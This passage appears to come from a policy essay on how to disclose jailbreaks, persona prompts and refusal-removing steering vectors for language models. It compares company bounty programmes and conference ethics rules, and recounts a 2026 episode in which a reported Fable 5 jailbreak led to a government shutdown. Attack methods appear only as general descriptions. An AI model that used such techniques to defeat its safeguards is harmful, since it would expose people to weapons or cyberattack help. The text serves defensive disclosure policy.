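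NCSC and AISI warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a disclosure programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They also left three questions open: how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models, how to judge severity without knowing where people use the model, and how public a programme should be.

Coordinated disclosure works well in software when the finder can identify a vendor, a patch fixes the flaw, the embargo ends, and people can agree on how serious it is. A new persona prompt for a hosted model, a method that works on many companies' models, and a steering vector for an open-weight model meet these conditions to different degrees.

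### Finding someone who can fix it

Whoever finds the persona prompt can easily identify the vendor, because one company runs the model. Getting that company to respond is harder, as Collu and colleagues discovered.

When the same technique changes the behaviour of many companies' models, disclosure involves several vendors. Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty code, and CERT/CC coordinates disclosure in such cases. But a coordinator can often find out which products contain that code. Language models share weaknesses because companies train them in similar ways, so the only way to find out which models are affected is to test them.

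Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that companies told about a flaw don't share the report with other companies by default, so the person who found it has to contact each one. Researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers had repeatedly asked the team where to report them. The team built a tool that can send one report to many organisations.

Project Zero's experience suggests that telling more developers raises the risk of a leak. One way to limit this risk is to send all developers a general description, so that they can test their own models, and give the working prompts only to those whose models fail. This wouldn't help much with a method as simple as many-shot jailbreaking, because describing it reveals nearly all of it. In such cases, warning all developers is usually better than telling only a few, because attackers are likely to find a simple method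 by themselves.

The finder of the steering vector knows who made the model but also needs to reach the companies that run copies of it, some of which will have trained their copies further. CERT/CC's practice of telling anyone who can contribute to a solution fits better here than Project Zero's practice of telling only the vendor, although neither can reach everyone who has downloaded the model.

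### Whether developers can patch a lever

A good software patch corrects the faulty code, so the original exploit fails on every computer that installs the patch. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of the flaw and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It recommended that disclosures emphasise mitigations, which reduce the danger without removing the flaw.

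Google goes further and doesn't believe disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers people to use the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote this statement and reply that the work need not take long, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

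There is evidence for both views. Anthropic quickly repaired Fable 5, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view, at least when a developer is under pressure to act. Two other cases fit Google's view. The persona technique of Collu and colleagues still worked on newer models, and AISI's automated attack still beat Anthropic's classifier months after the company learned of it.

The two sides mean different things by a fix. Developers can often block a known technique within weeks, but nobody knows how to stop a model from being swayed by the character it plays or the examples it reads. Blocking techniques that quickly is enough to make private reports worthwhile, even if Google is right about the second kind of fix. In their reply, Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say how long a block lasts once attackers start adjusting their prompts, or how many harmless requests it stops. A developer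 could measure a block's durability by estimating how much more an attacker has to spend to find another way in, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does when it compares models.

Software researchers also have experience with slow repairs. Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of computer processors, and vendors couldn't simply replace every chip. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days while vendors prepared mitigations, but it still reported the flaws. It had granted only ten such exceptions among 2,103 flaws by July 2025. The same reasoning would favour a longer embargo for a jailbreak that is hard to fix, along with a private report that lets the developer start on partial defences.

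Another software custom would be dangerous for AI researchers to copy. When a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero treats it as an ordinary bug and publishes the details. This is reasonable if the vendor has judged the flaw harmless, and Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with vendors about severity. But Google says it keeps jailbreaks out of disclosure programmes because they are hard to fix. A researcher who took this exclusion as permission to publish a working prompt could release a serious jailbreak that hasn't been fixed.

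### How long to keep a lever secret

Software users often take weeks to install a patch, but a fix to a hosted model reaches everyone at once. This is a reason to give developers less than the traditional 90 days for jailbreaks that a filter can stop. AISI gave Anthropic and OpenAI six weeks' notice, close to CERT/CC's 45 days.

Attackers also learn less from a repair when the model is hosted. Anyone can download a software patch and compare it with the old version, which is why Project Zero no longer waits to publish after a patch. An attacker can't download a hosted model's filters. They may notice that a prompt has stopped working, but someone who never had the prompt learns very little. Waiting a few weeks after the repair therefore still keeps the method secret, and the developer can use that time to check whether small variations get through.

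This also helps when a method works on many companies' models. In software, the first vendor to release a patch may reveal the flaw to people attacking other vendors' products, so vendors try to release their patches together. AI companies can add their filters as soon as they are ready. But they still need a common publication date, because the published details could be used against a company that hasn't yet repaired its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to tell all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Without a limit, publication would have to wait for the slowest company.

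The length of an embargo should also depend on how likely someone else is to find the same method. A long embargo on a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would probably achieve little, because FAR.AI found such jailbreaks so cheaply. A researcher who found one for Claude Fable 5, where FAR.AI found none, would have more reason to expect it to stay secret while Anthropic worked on a fix.

Deciding what to do is harder when the deadline passes and the developer has done nothing. Software researchers publish anyway. Project Zero argues that this gives attackers little help in the short term, because its reports usually describe only one of the several flaws an attacker needs. Turning a report into a reliable attack takes much more work, and anyone who can do that work could probably find another flaw.

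That argument doesn't apply to a working persona prompt, which is usually the whole attack and takes no skill to copy. A missed deadline is a good reason to announce that the weakness exists, how often exploiting it works and how long the developer has known. Announcing this puts pressure on the developer without giving attackers the method. Publishing the technical details of a software flaw can at least help users protect themselves, but an ordinary chatbot user can't use a jailbreak prompt for protection.

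### Agreeing on severity

Software organisations disagree about whether the deadline for disclosing a flaw should depend on its severity. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner for an especially serious threat, and Anthropic allows 30 days for its more severe findings and 45 for the rest. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw does, but not how likely attackers are to find it.

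Her argument works well for deciding how long an embargo should last, but not for deciding whether to release a working jailbreak once the embargo ends, because that depends on how much damage it could do. Software researchers can usually expect that users will eventually install a patch, after which even a severe flaw does little harm. But publishing a severe jailbreak remains risky if the developer has blocked only the wording reported to it.

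Severity is also harder to score for a lever than for a software flaw. The same persona prompt may produce insults from a weak model and useful help with a cyberattack from a strong one. A lever that works on ten companies' models could need ten scores, and each score might change when that company releases a new model. The score for a steering vector depends on what the open-weight model can do once it stops refusing. The Frontier Model Forum's rating system, which Ferreira likens to the one used for software, could give companies a common scale, but they would still have to agree on which model and which use to grade.

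### Open-weight models

Neither software vendors nor AI developers can force people to update what they have already downloaded, and old versions of programs stay in use for years. But most people want a software patch because it protects them from attackers. A stronger safeguard in an AI model restricts the person who installs it, so someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses more often.

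Software disclosure rules assume that publishing a flaw helps the people at risk protect themselves. If a researcher publishes an unfixed flaw in a program that a hospital uses, the hospital can switch the program off or disconnect the computer. The assumption doesn't hold for a steering vector that removes a model's refusals. The hospital can't protect itself by changing its own copy of the model, because the attacker is running a different copy. It has to strengthen its networks instead, which it could do without knowing anything about the vector.

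An embargo can still be useful for a limited time. Companies that offer an open-weight model through their own servers can add classifiers before the finding becomes public, and the original developer can test its next model and try to make the technique less effective. After that, no further repairs are coming, so waiting longer will not make a finished vector safe to release. Researchers who still keep it private are withholding it permanently, and they have to justify the decision on those grounds.

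Withholding a finished vector protects people only if attackers can't easily make their own. Attackers often can now that Arditi and colleagues have published their method, so withholding another vector of the same kind would make little difference. The case for secrecy would be stronger for a new method that worked on models built to resist the old one, particularly if the developer was about to release a more capable model.

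Reporting a method for changing an open-weight model's behaviour is most useful before the weights are released, because the developer can still change the model or decide not to release it. Outside researchers seldom have access that early, but they often study one model in a series, and a method that works on the current version may well work on the next. They can help by sending the method to the developer as soon as they have it.

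## What AI companies accept, reward and forbid

AI companies often pay researchers who privately report ordinary software flaws, but most exclude jailbreaks from these reward programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for the most dangerous kinds, though they usually want the researcher to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) first, which forbids the researcher to reveal what it covers.

### Where a report can go

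Suppose a researcher has found a universal jailbreak that gets help with biological weapons from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI).

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for people who find ways to abuse its products. It covers, for example, text that hijacks another user's AI agent, if it works at least half the time. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, for which researchers have to apply to a separate, private Bio Bounty Program. OpenAI (2026) made that program ongoing on 9 July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. To win the spring round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a researcher had to find one prompt that got answers to five biological questions in a fresh chat without triggering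 OpenAI's moderation.

Anthropic runs a similar private programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological information. In 2024 it offered $15,000. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers running.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal biological jailbreaks from the public (Anthropic, 2025), so a researcher it turns down can still report one through the form linked in *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Anthropic doesn't promise to pay for these reports or reply to them. The rules of its ordinary security bounty give an email address for reporting other jailbreaks.

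Google, Meta and xAI offer much less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that all three exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws. The pair tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons in its products. They could mark a reply as unsafe but had nowhere to explain the method behind it, and nobody acknowledged the report. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that submitting it does not guarantee action.

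xAI sends people with model problems to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of what he describes as step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated response and nothing more.

The table sets out the terms for jailbreaks. The last row relies on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

| Programme | Accepts | Pays | NDA | Publishing after a fix | Telling other companies | Legal protection |
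|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Yes | NDA covers all findings | Unclear | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Anthropic, biological | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent | Apparently needs consent | Authorised testing on a supplied model |
| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | Nothing | No | Yes, once both sides agree on timing | Yes | Not mentioned in the announcement |
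| Google, Meta, xAI | Jailbreaks excluded | Nothing | No | No agreed terms | No agreed terms | No specific promise |

The researcher in the example therefore has a reason to contact all five companies before signing anything. If they join OpenAI's programme first, the NDA may prevent them from warning the other four, whose models have the same weakness.

Legal protection is uncertain too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. In its security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. But the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so someone who finds one can't be sure the promise applies. People who join the private programmes at least have permission to test.

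The rewards also suggest how companies rank these problems. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top payment for an exceptional security flaw to $172,000 including bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is more than three times what it pays for a universal biological jailbreak. Typical payments may differ less, but this gap fits Schneier's point that companies neglect flaws that harm other people rather than the company.

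Most other ways of changing a model's behaviour earn no reward. A persona prompt that makes a chatbot manipulate a lonely user, for example, involves neither biology nor a cyberattack. OpenAI may reward it case by case under the public safety bounty, but only if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix, which is rare for persona prompts. No programme in the table offers a reward for a steering vector.

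### Why companies want silence, and the case against it

Companies' reasons for excluding jailbreaks from bounty programmes differ from their reasons for keeping accepted ones secret. OpenAI excluded them because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and need substantial research, according to its bounty rules on the platform Bugcrowd in 2024. Google objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on much the same grounds. This is a poor reason to turn reports away when a developer can still block the particular technique.

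A better justification for secrecy is that participants in Anthropic's programme see the harmful biological questions it uses for testing and may learn how its classifiers work, and an attacker would want both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that publishing a jailbreak before the company can fix it may cause serious harm. Anthropic said it kept an earlier round invite-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly.

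They complain that the confidentiality rules never expire. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they took part, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, model replies, findings and communications. Neither company gives a date after which researchers may say publicly that a safeguard failed.

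Anthropic sets a deadline of 30 or 45 days when it reports flaws in other people's software. A working jailbreak is more dangerous to publish than most patched software flaws, so the same deadline shouldn't apply to the jailbreak prompt. But that greater danger doesn't explain why a researcher can't announce that a universal jailbreak existed and how long it took to fix, a year after the fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They worry that such terms leave researchers with two bad choices, staying silent permanently or posting the jailbreak on social media. Nobody has counted how many capable researchers stay away, and the pair's evidence that people are opting out is thin. It consists mostly of critical Hacker News comments about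 OpenAI's spring bounty, including one from a commenter with an interest in the area who wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

They also object that companies judge how serious their own failures are. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide what to pay, at its "sole criteria and discretion". A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to call a successful attack minor, and the person who found it can't appeal. Even FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, finds that companies dispute the severity of what it reports. Researchers can exaggerate too, since a severe finding brings them more money and attention, so the case for an outside grader doesn't depend on companies acting in bad faith.

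Fear of lawsuits may further discourage companies from acknowledging reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report has less of a record. This could explain xAI's silence, but it's also possible that nobody there read the report.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares the companies more broadly, using grades from a panel of outside experts. On risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. These grades cover much more than jailbreak reports. Google received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic even though it has no programme for jailbreaks, so the grades are a poor guide to how well a company treats someone who finds one.

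### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 a private report about one jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of the world's most capable models. The accounts of this come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, and from journalists who often relied on anonymous sources.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. A small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected.

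Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon called government officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies did the same that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with the White House, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

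On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred every foreign national from using the models. Tom's Hardware reports that this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

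Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. Although its tests showed that weaker models could do the same things, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also caused more false alarms for Fable 5 users during ordinary coding and debugging, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reports. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it.

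On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the group. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and applies only to the technique Amazon reported. It doesn't show how the classifier handles a reworded version. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tried both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware confirms that CAISI reviewed them before the government lifted the controls, but not what it concluded. Both sides also had reasons to settle. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which an open fight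 with the government could have disrupted.

### Why nobody could agree how serious it was

Anthropic and the officials disagreed partly because Anthropic looked at what the technique had produced, while the officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker models could produce the same results. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, while Anthropic insists that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. One official said that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's tests on weaker models couldn't settle the officials' worry, because that required evidence of how much further the technique could go.

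Anthropic has since explained how it distinguishes minor jailbreaks from harmful ones. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within that margin, a narrow harmful one gets it to help with a particular dangerous task, and a universal one gets it to help with a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. Moussouris, who had read the report, also told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

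Anthropic's later severity scale would probably have rated the finding at or near the bottom, because the scale compares a jailbreak with tools attackers already have. A shared scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about, but it might not have ended the argument. The scale grades demonstrated techniques, and officials also feared what the next attempt might reveal. They also disliked Anthropic's response. One source told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

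Under government pressure, Anthropic quickly made a repair without anyone posting a prompt, but few researchers have access to the White House. Barton-Cooper told xAI about a universal jailbreak with apparent chemical weapons instructions and got an automated reply. When Amazon told officials about a far narrower problem, two models went offline worldwide. The effect of a private report depended heavily on who sent it, which is a good argument for having a neutral party grade reports before companies and governments react to them.

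### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced a new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, run on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. It also promised to monitor its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock and to start preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class.

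Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms as much more open than usual, and would like the same terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The drawback is that Anthropic pays nothing for cyber jailbreaks reported this way. A researcher can earn up to $35,000 for a biological jailbreak, but has to keep it confidential.

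They attribute the contrast to outside pressure, arguing that Anthropic opened the cyber channel because it needed to reassure the government and faced no similar pressure over biology. The timing supports this, but Anthropic had been loosening its rules on cyber findings before June. Under its security bounty, it already supported researchers who wanted to publish ordinary flaws, and promised never to restrict them from telling other organisations about similar ones. In May, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that Anthropic was changing the terms of Project Glasswing, under which partners use Mythos to look for software vulnerabilities. Partners had previously had to keep their findings inside the programme, but could now share them with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards.

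One reason to treat cyber and biological jailbreaks differently is also practical. Security staff can use details of a cyber jailbreak to prepare for the attacks it makes possible and to patch the software those attacks would target, but no comparable fix could protect people from a new pathogen within a few weeks. Anthropic cites security experts' long-held view that finding software flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, but few people would say the same about instructions for a biological weapon.

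This justifies keeping the biological questions, the answers and probably the prompts secret, but not a ban on revealing that a resolved jailbreak existed, since that fact gives an attacker almost no help. The open programme also has a weakness, because an agreement to coordinate timing contains no deadline. Under its security bounty rules, Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else. If it uses the same rule for jailbreaks, it could delay a paper indefinitely. Software vendors did this to Project Zero until the team set a fixed deadline.

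### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave want changed

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each company to make four changes now:

1. **Limit the NDA.** It should cover harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and to warn governments and other affected companies.
2. **Publish the grading rubric.** An expert should be able to tell from it whether a finding counts as severe. If the company does the grading, researchers should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. Senior management would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would include such decisions in published statistics.
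3. **Accept reports all year,** across many kinds of harm.
4. **Share jailbreak data and defences** with other developers regularly.

The first change would bring the most benefit for the least risk. It would let the public learn how often safeguards fail, and AISI already drew the same distinction when it published the idea behind its attack but withheld the working strings. The second needs care in biology, where a rubric detailed enough to settle disputes might show an attacker which pieces of information matter most. A company could publish the general criteria and give the detailed version to vetted experts. The third was already partly in place when it was proposed, since both companies' biological programmes had become ongoing.

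Eventually, they want their proposed clearinghouse to take over. It would warn companies and governments under an embargo, check who is submitting, and grade each finding on a common scale. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks people found and how long fixes took.

A clearinghouse would solve the problem of a researcher who needs to warn five companies but may lose the right to warn four of them. But it would hold working jailbreaks for many leading models, making it an obvious target for thieves, and it would depend on money from the companies it graded. After June 2026, developers may also hesitate to join a system that tells the government about every serious finding. One person told Axios that the export controls amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Companies are more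 likely to accept reports to the government if each one comes with a grade that both sides have agreed to respect.

Anthropic has already promised the US government that it will notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. That gives officials an earlier warning than they had in June, but Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are significant.

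### Routes that cross company lines

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange jailbreaks and defences directly. A company that learns of a jailbreak can then alert competitors whose models may share the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without that information, a researcher who tells one member has no way to know whether the warning reached the rest. The agreement also has no channel for outsiders to submit findings.

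FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting tool for people outside AI companies. Longpre and colleagues from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released it in July 2026. It can pass a report into the process CERT/CC uses for software, so that an experienced coordinator can contact the companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tool an early step and note that it works only if developers choose to engage. As with software flaws, it also raises the question of how much detail to publish. Applying CERT/CC's 45-day deadline to a jailbreak would be useful if the centre announced only the weakness and how the companies had responded, but dangerous if it released a prompt that still worked. Researchers need to know which to expect before they submit a jailbreak.

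Outside testers can also set their own terms. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* under which it gives developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and a small number of other severe safeguard failures. It puts most findings about a model's behaviour in a separate category because, it says, they don't resemble security flaws with a specific technical fix. It also says it wants to preserve its freedom to publish and to hold developers accountable. AEF-1, an industry standard, now requires independent evaluators to publish and follow a policy of this kind.

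The distinction works well for methods of changing a model's behaviour. If a model flatters its users or drifts into a different character during long conversations, users benefit from hearing about it promptly, and an attacker gains little. A persona that gets a model to help with cyberattacks should be treated like a universal jailbreak. A tester who has published such a policy in advance can also cite it when a company asks for more secrecy than the finding requires.

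### Papers by the companies' own researchers

The reporting terms bind outsiders and don't set out how a company decides whether its own staff may publish a cheap way to change a model's behaviour. The best evidence of how companies decide is what they have released. Anthropic treated many-shot jailbreaking and persona vectors differently and didn't explain why, so outsiders can't infer a clear rule from the two cases.

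A company's researchers also face different incentives from the participants in its bounty programme. An employee who finds a way to break the company's own model can get it fixed without filling in a reporting form, but needs the employer's goodwill to publish. An outsider who signs Anthropic's NDA also needs Anthropic's permission to publish, although Anthropic can publish the outsider's submission without asking. If companies published the criteria they apply to their own papers, outsiders could ask for the same treatment.

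## What conferences require of authors

Researchers inside and outside AI companies often use the same conferences to present ways of changing a model's behaviour. A conference can't stop anyone from publishing elsewhere, but academics need accepted papers for their careers, so its rules influence what they release and whom they tell. Computer security conferences generally have more detailed requirements than machine learning conferences.

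### Machine learning conferences

In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) asks anyone who exposes a security vulnerability to "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works for ordinary software, but Google, Meta and xAI have no such procedure for jailbreaks, and a researcher who signed OpenAI's NDA might be unable to submit a paper. The rule is also hard to apply to an open-weight model, because everyone who runs a downloaded copy is a system owner.

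NeurIPS also wants authors to add safeguards when they release models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. That would apply to a modified model that no longer refuses requests. The clause doesn't mention prompts or steering vectors, although someone could use either to get the same result.

Authors must supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. The 2026 handbook lists both describing the code and providing it among the ways to do this, so researchers who publish an attack have some room to withhold the program.

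If a reviewer thinks a paper breaks the code of ethics, ethics reviewers comment on it. They can't reject the paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, however good the science is.

ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods and explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways of reducing those risks, but doesn't expect them to cover every speculative misuse of a general-purpose method. That exemption might cover a new way of finding steering vectors for many traits, but it should not cover a method for removing refusals, because hobbyists already use such methods on open-weight models.

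ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences on language processing, uses a checklist to ask authors about potential risks, including malicious uses and adversarial attacks. It suggests limiting access to models and publishing defences alongside attacks. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, and that answer alone is not grounds for rejection. The checklist therefore prompts authors to consider misuse but does not require them to prevent it.

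### Security conferences

Security conferences tightened their rules partly because of an experiment in which researchers tested, without the developers' consent, whether they could slip flaws into the widely used Linux operating system. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, recount that a leading conference accepted the paper before its authors withdrew it. During peer review, the authors had consulted their university's ethics board, which decided that the study didn't involve human subjects. Conferences then set up their own ethics committees.

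USENIX Security lists jailbreaks among the attacks it considers relevant. For its 2026 conference, every paper needed an appendix on ethics, normally based on a stakeholder analysis. In such an analysis, authors list everyone the work might affect and describe how both the experiments and the publication could help or harm them. They explain what they did to reduce the harms, name those that remain, and give separate reasons for doing the research and for publishing it. For a paper on a new persona prompt, the list would include the model's developer, its customers, and people who might be attacked with the model's help.

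*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors may otherwise overlook such harms because they don't know what their work implies. USENIX Security also tells authors not to decide first and then look for an argument to support the decision. Nor can they simply copy the reasoning of an earlier paper, such as Anthropic's on many-shot jailbreaking, because circumstances change.

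USENIX Security expects authors to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. It may reject a paper if its authors didn't report the vulnerability before submission and can't justify the delay. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened. If the vulnerability affects many organisations, USENIX Security suggests reporting it through a coordinator such as CISA.

IEEE S&P, the Symposium on Security and Privacy, also made an ethics section compulsory in 2026, but it gives authors longer to report vulnerabilities. They have until the rebuttal deadline, when their replies to reviewers are due, and the chairs allow more time only in exceptional cases. The symposium's research ethics committee checks papers that reviewers flag and can recommend rejecting them.

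ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires an ethics section only if the work raises ethical concerns, and refers authors to the USENIX Security policy for details. It also excludes machine learning papers that only present "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes". This exclusion is close to Rando's view that another variation on a known jailbreak doesn't deserve a paper.

NDSS, another leading security conference, asks authors to anticipate and address the harm that conducting and publishing their research could cause, according to *Recognition Without Mitigation*.

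| Conference, 2026 | Ethics statement | When to tell the developer | Code, data and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist required, separate section optional | Follow the owner's procedure | Enough information to reproduce the results |
| USENIX Security | Required | On discovery, and before submission | Required at submission unless authors explain why not |
| IEEE S&P | Required | By the rebuttal deadline | Strongly encouraged |
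| ACM CCS | Required if the work raises concerns | As for USENIX Security | Required if the results depend on them, unless authors justify withholding them |

The two strictest conferences are changing their requirements in different ways for 2027. IEEE S&P now asks authors who develop new kinds of attack to discuss in detail whether and how people could use those attacks for harm. The 2027 call from USENIX Security (2026) still requires an appendix on open science but only recommends one on ethics. USENIX authors therefore have to explain in an appendix why they withheld a prompt, but not why they published one.

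### When sharing and preventing harm conflict

Security conferences use the term "artifacts" for the code, data, prompts and other materials behind a paper. Reviewers need them to check the results, but an artifact may also be a working attack.

USENIX Security and ACM CCS make disclosure the default but let authors argue for an exception. USENIX Security accepts that authors may need to keep an attack from being misused "before defenses are deployed", and ACM CCS recognises the danger of releasing adversarial methods too early. Authors must state what they are withholding and why. A paper about a new jailbreak can therefore meet these requirements by describing the method, reporting the results and explaining why the prompts are missing.

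USENIX Security accepts a paper on condition that any artifacts supplied at submission stay publicly available. Taken literally, this means that an author who shows reviewers a working jailbreak has agreed to publish it if the paper is accepted. Authors must therefore decide what to withhold before reviewers can advise them, and reviewers must judge the paper without any prompts the authors withhold.

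ACM CCS keeps artifacts confidential during review and allows only the assigned reviewers to use them. It also encourages authors to supply partial, synthetic or redacted versions when they can't share everything. This suits jailbreak research, because reviewers can check a sample of the evidence without it becoming public. But reviewers may reject a paper if a central claim depends on something the authors don't supply and don't convincingly justify withholding.

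Both exceptions seem to be meant for temporary dangers, but the danger from a steering vector that removes refusals from an open-weight model isn't temporary. An author could argue that the exception never expires in this case, and a reviewer could reply that it was never meant to apply, but neither conference says which is right.

Authors who only need to delay publication can ask USENIX Security for an embargo. Final versions of the first batch of 2026 papers were due on 15 January, and authors could keep theirs private until the conference opened on 12 August. That is nearly seven months, whereas AISI gave Anthropic and OpenAI six weeks' notice.

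### What authors report

Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers that four leading security conferences published in 2024, before most of these requirements existed. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them, or 73%. That figure overstates the neglect, because most of the 839 contained proofs, system designs or similar work and did not report specific vulnerabilities.

Authors were much more likely to discuss ethics when their research involved people. Of 116 such papers, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the rest. Universities usually require ethics approval for human studies, so these authors already had a procedure to follow.

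Across all the papers, 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, but only 159 discussed the balance between risks and benefits. Leaving out that discussion would be hard to justify for a jailbreak, although an author might see little risk left to discuss once a developer has patched a software flaw.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, some of whom had served as reviewers or on ethics committees. Most described ethics as weighing possible harm against possible benefit, but they differed in the values they considered and the decisions they reached. One thought it could be unethical "to not do a little harm" if the research did a lot of good. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so the whole field may be even less consistent.

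*Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, surveys 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that attack computer systems. It found that 57% of the papers acknowledged that their work was dual-use, meaning that attackers as well as defenders could use it. Only 15% reported a concrete step to reduce the risk of misuse.

Authors took much more care to protect their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described precautions such as running the agent on an isolated network or having a person approve its actions. These precautions don't stop someone who downloads the agent from using it to attack a hospital.

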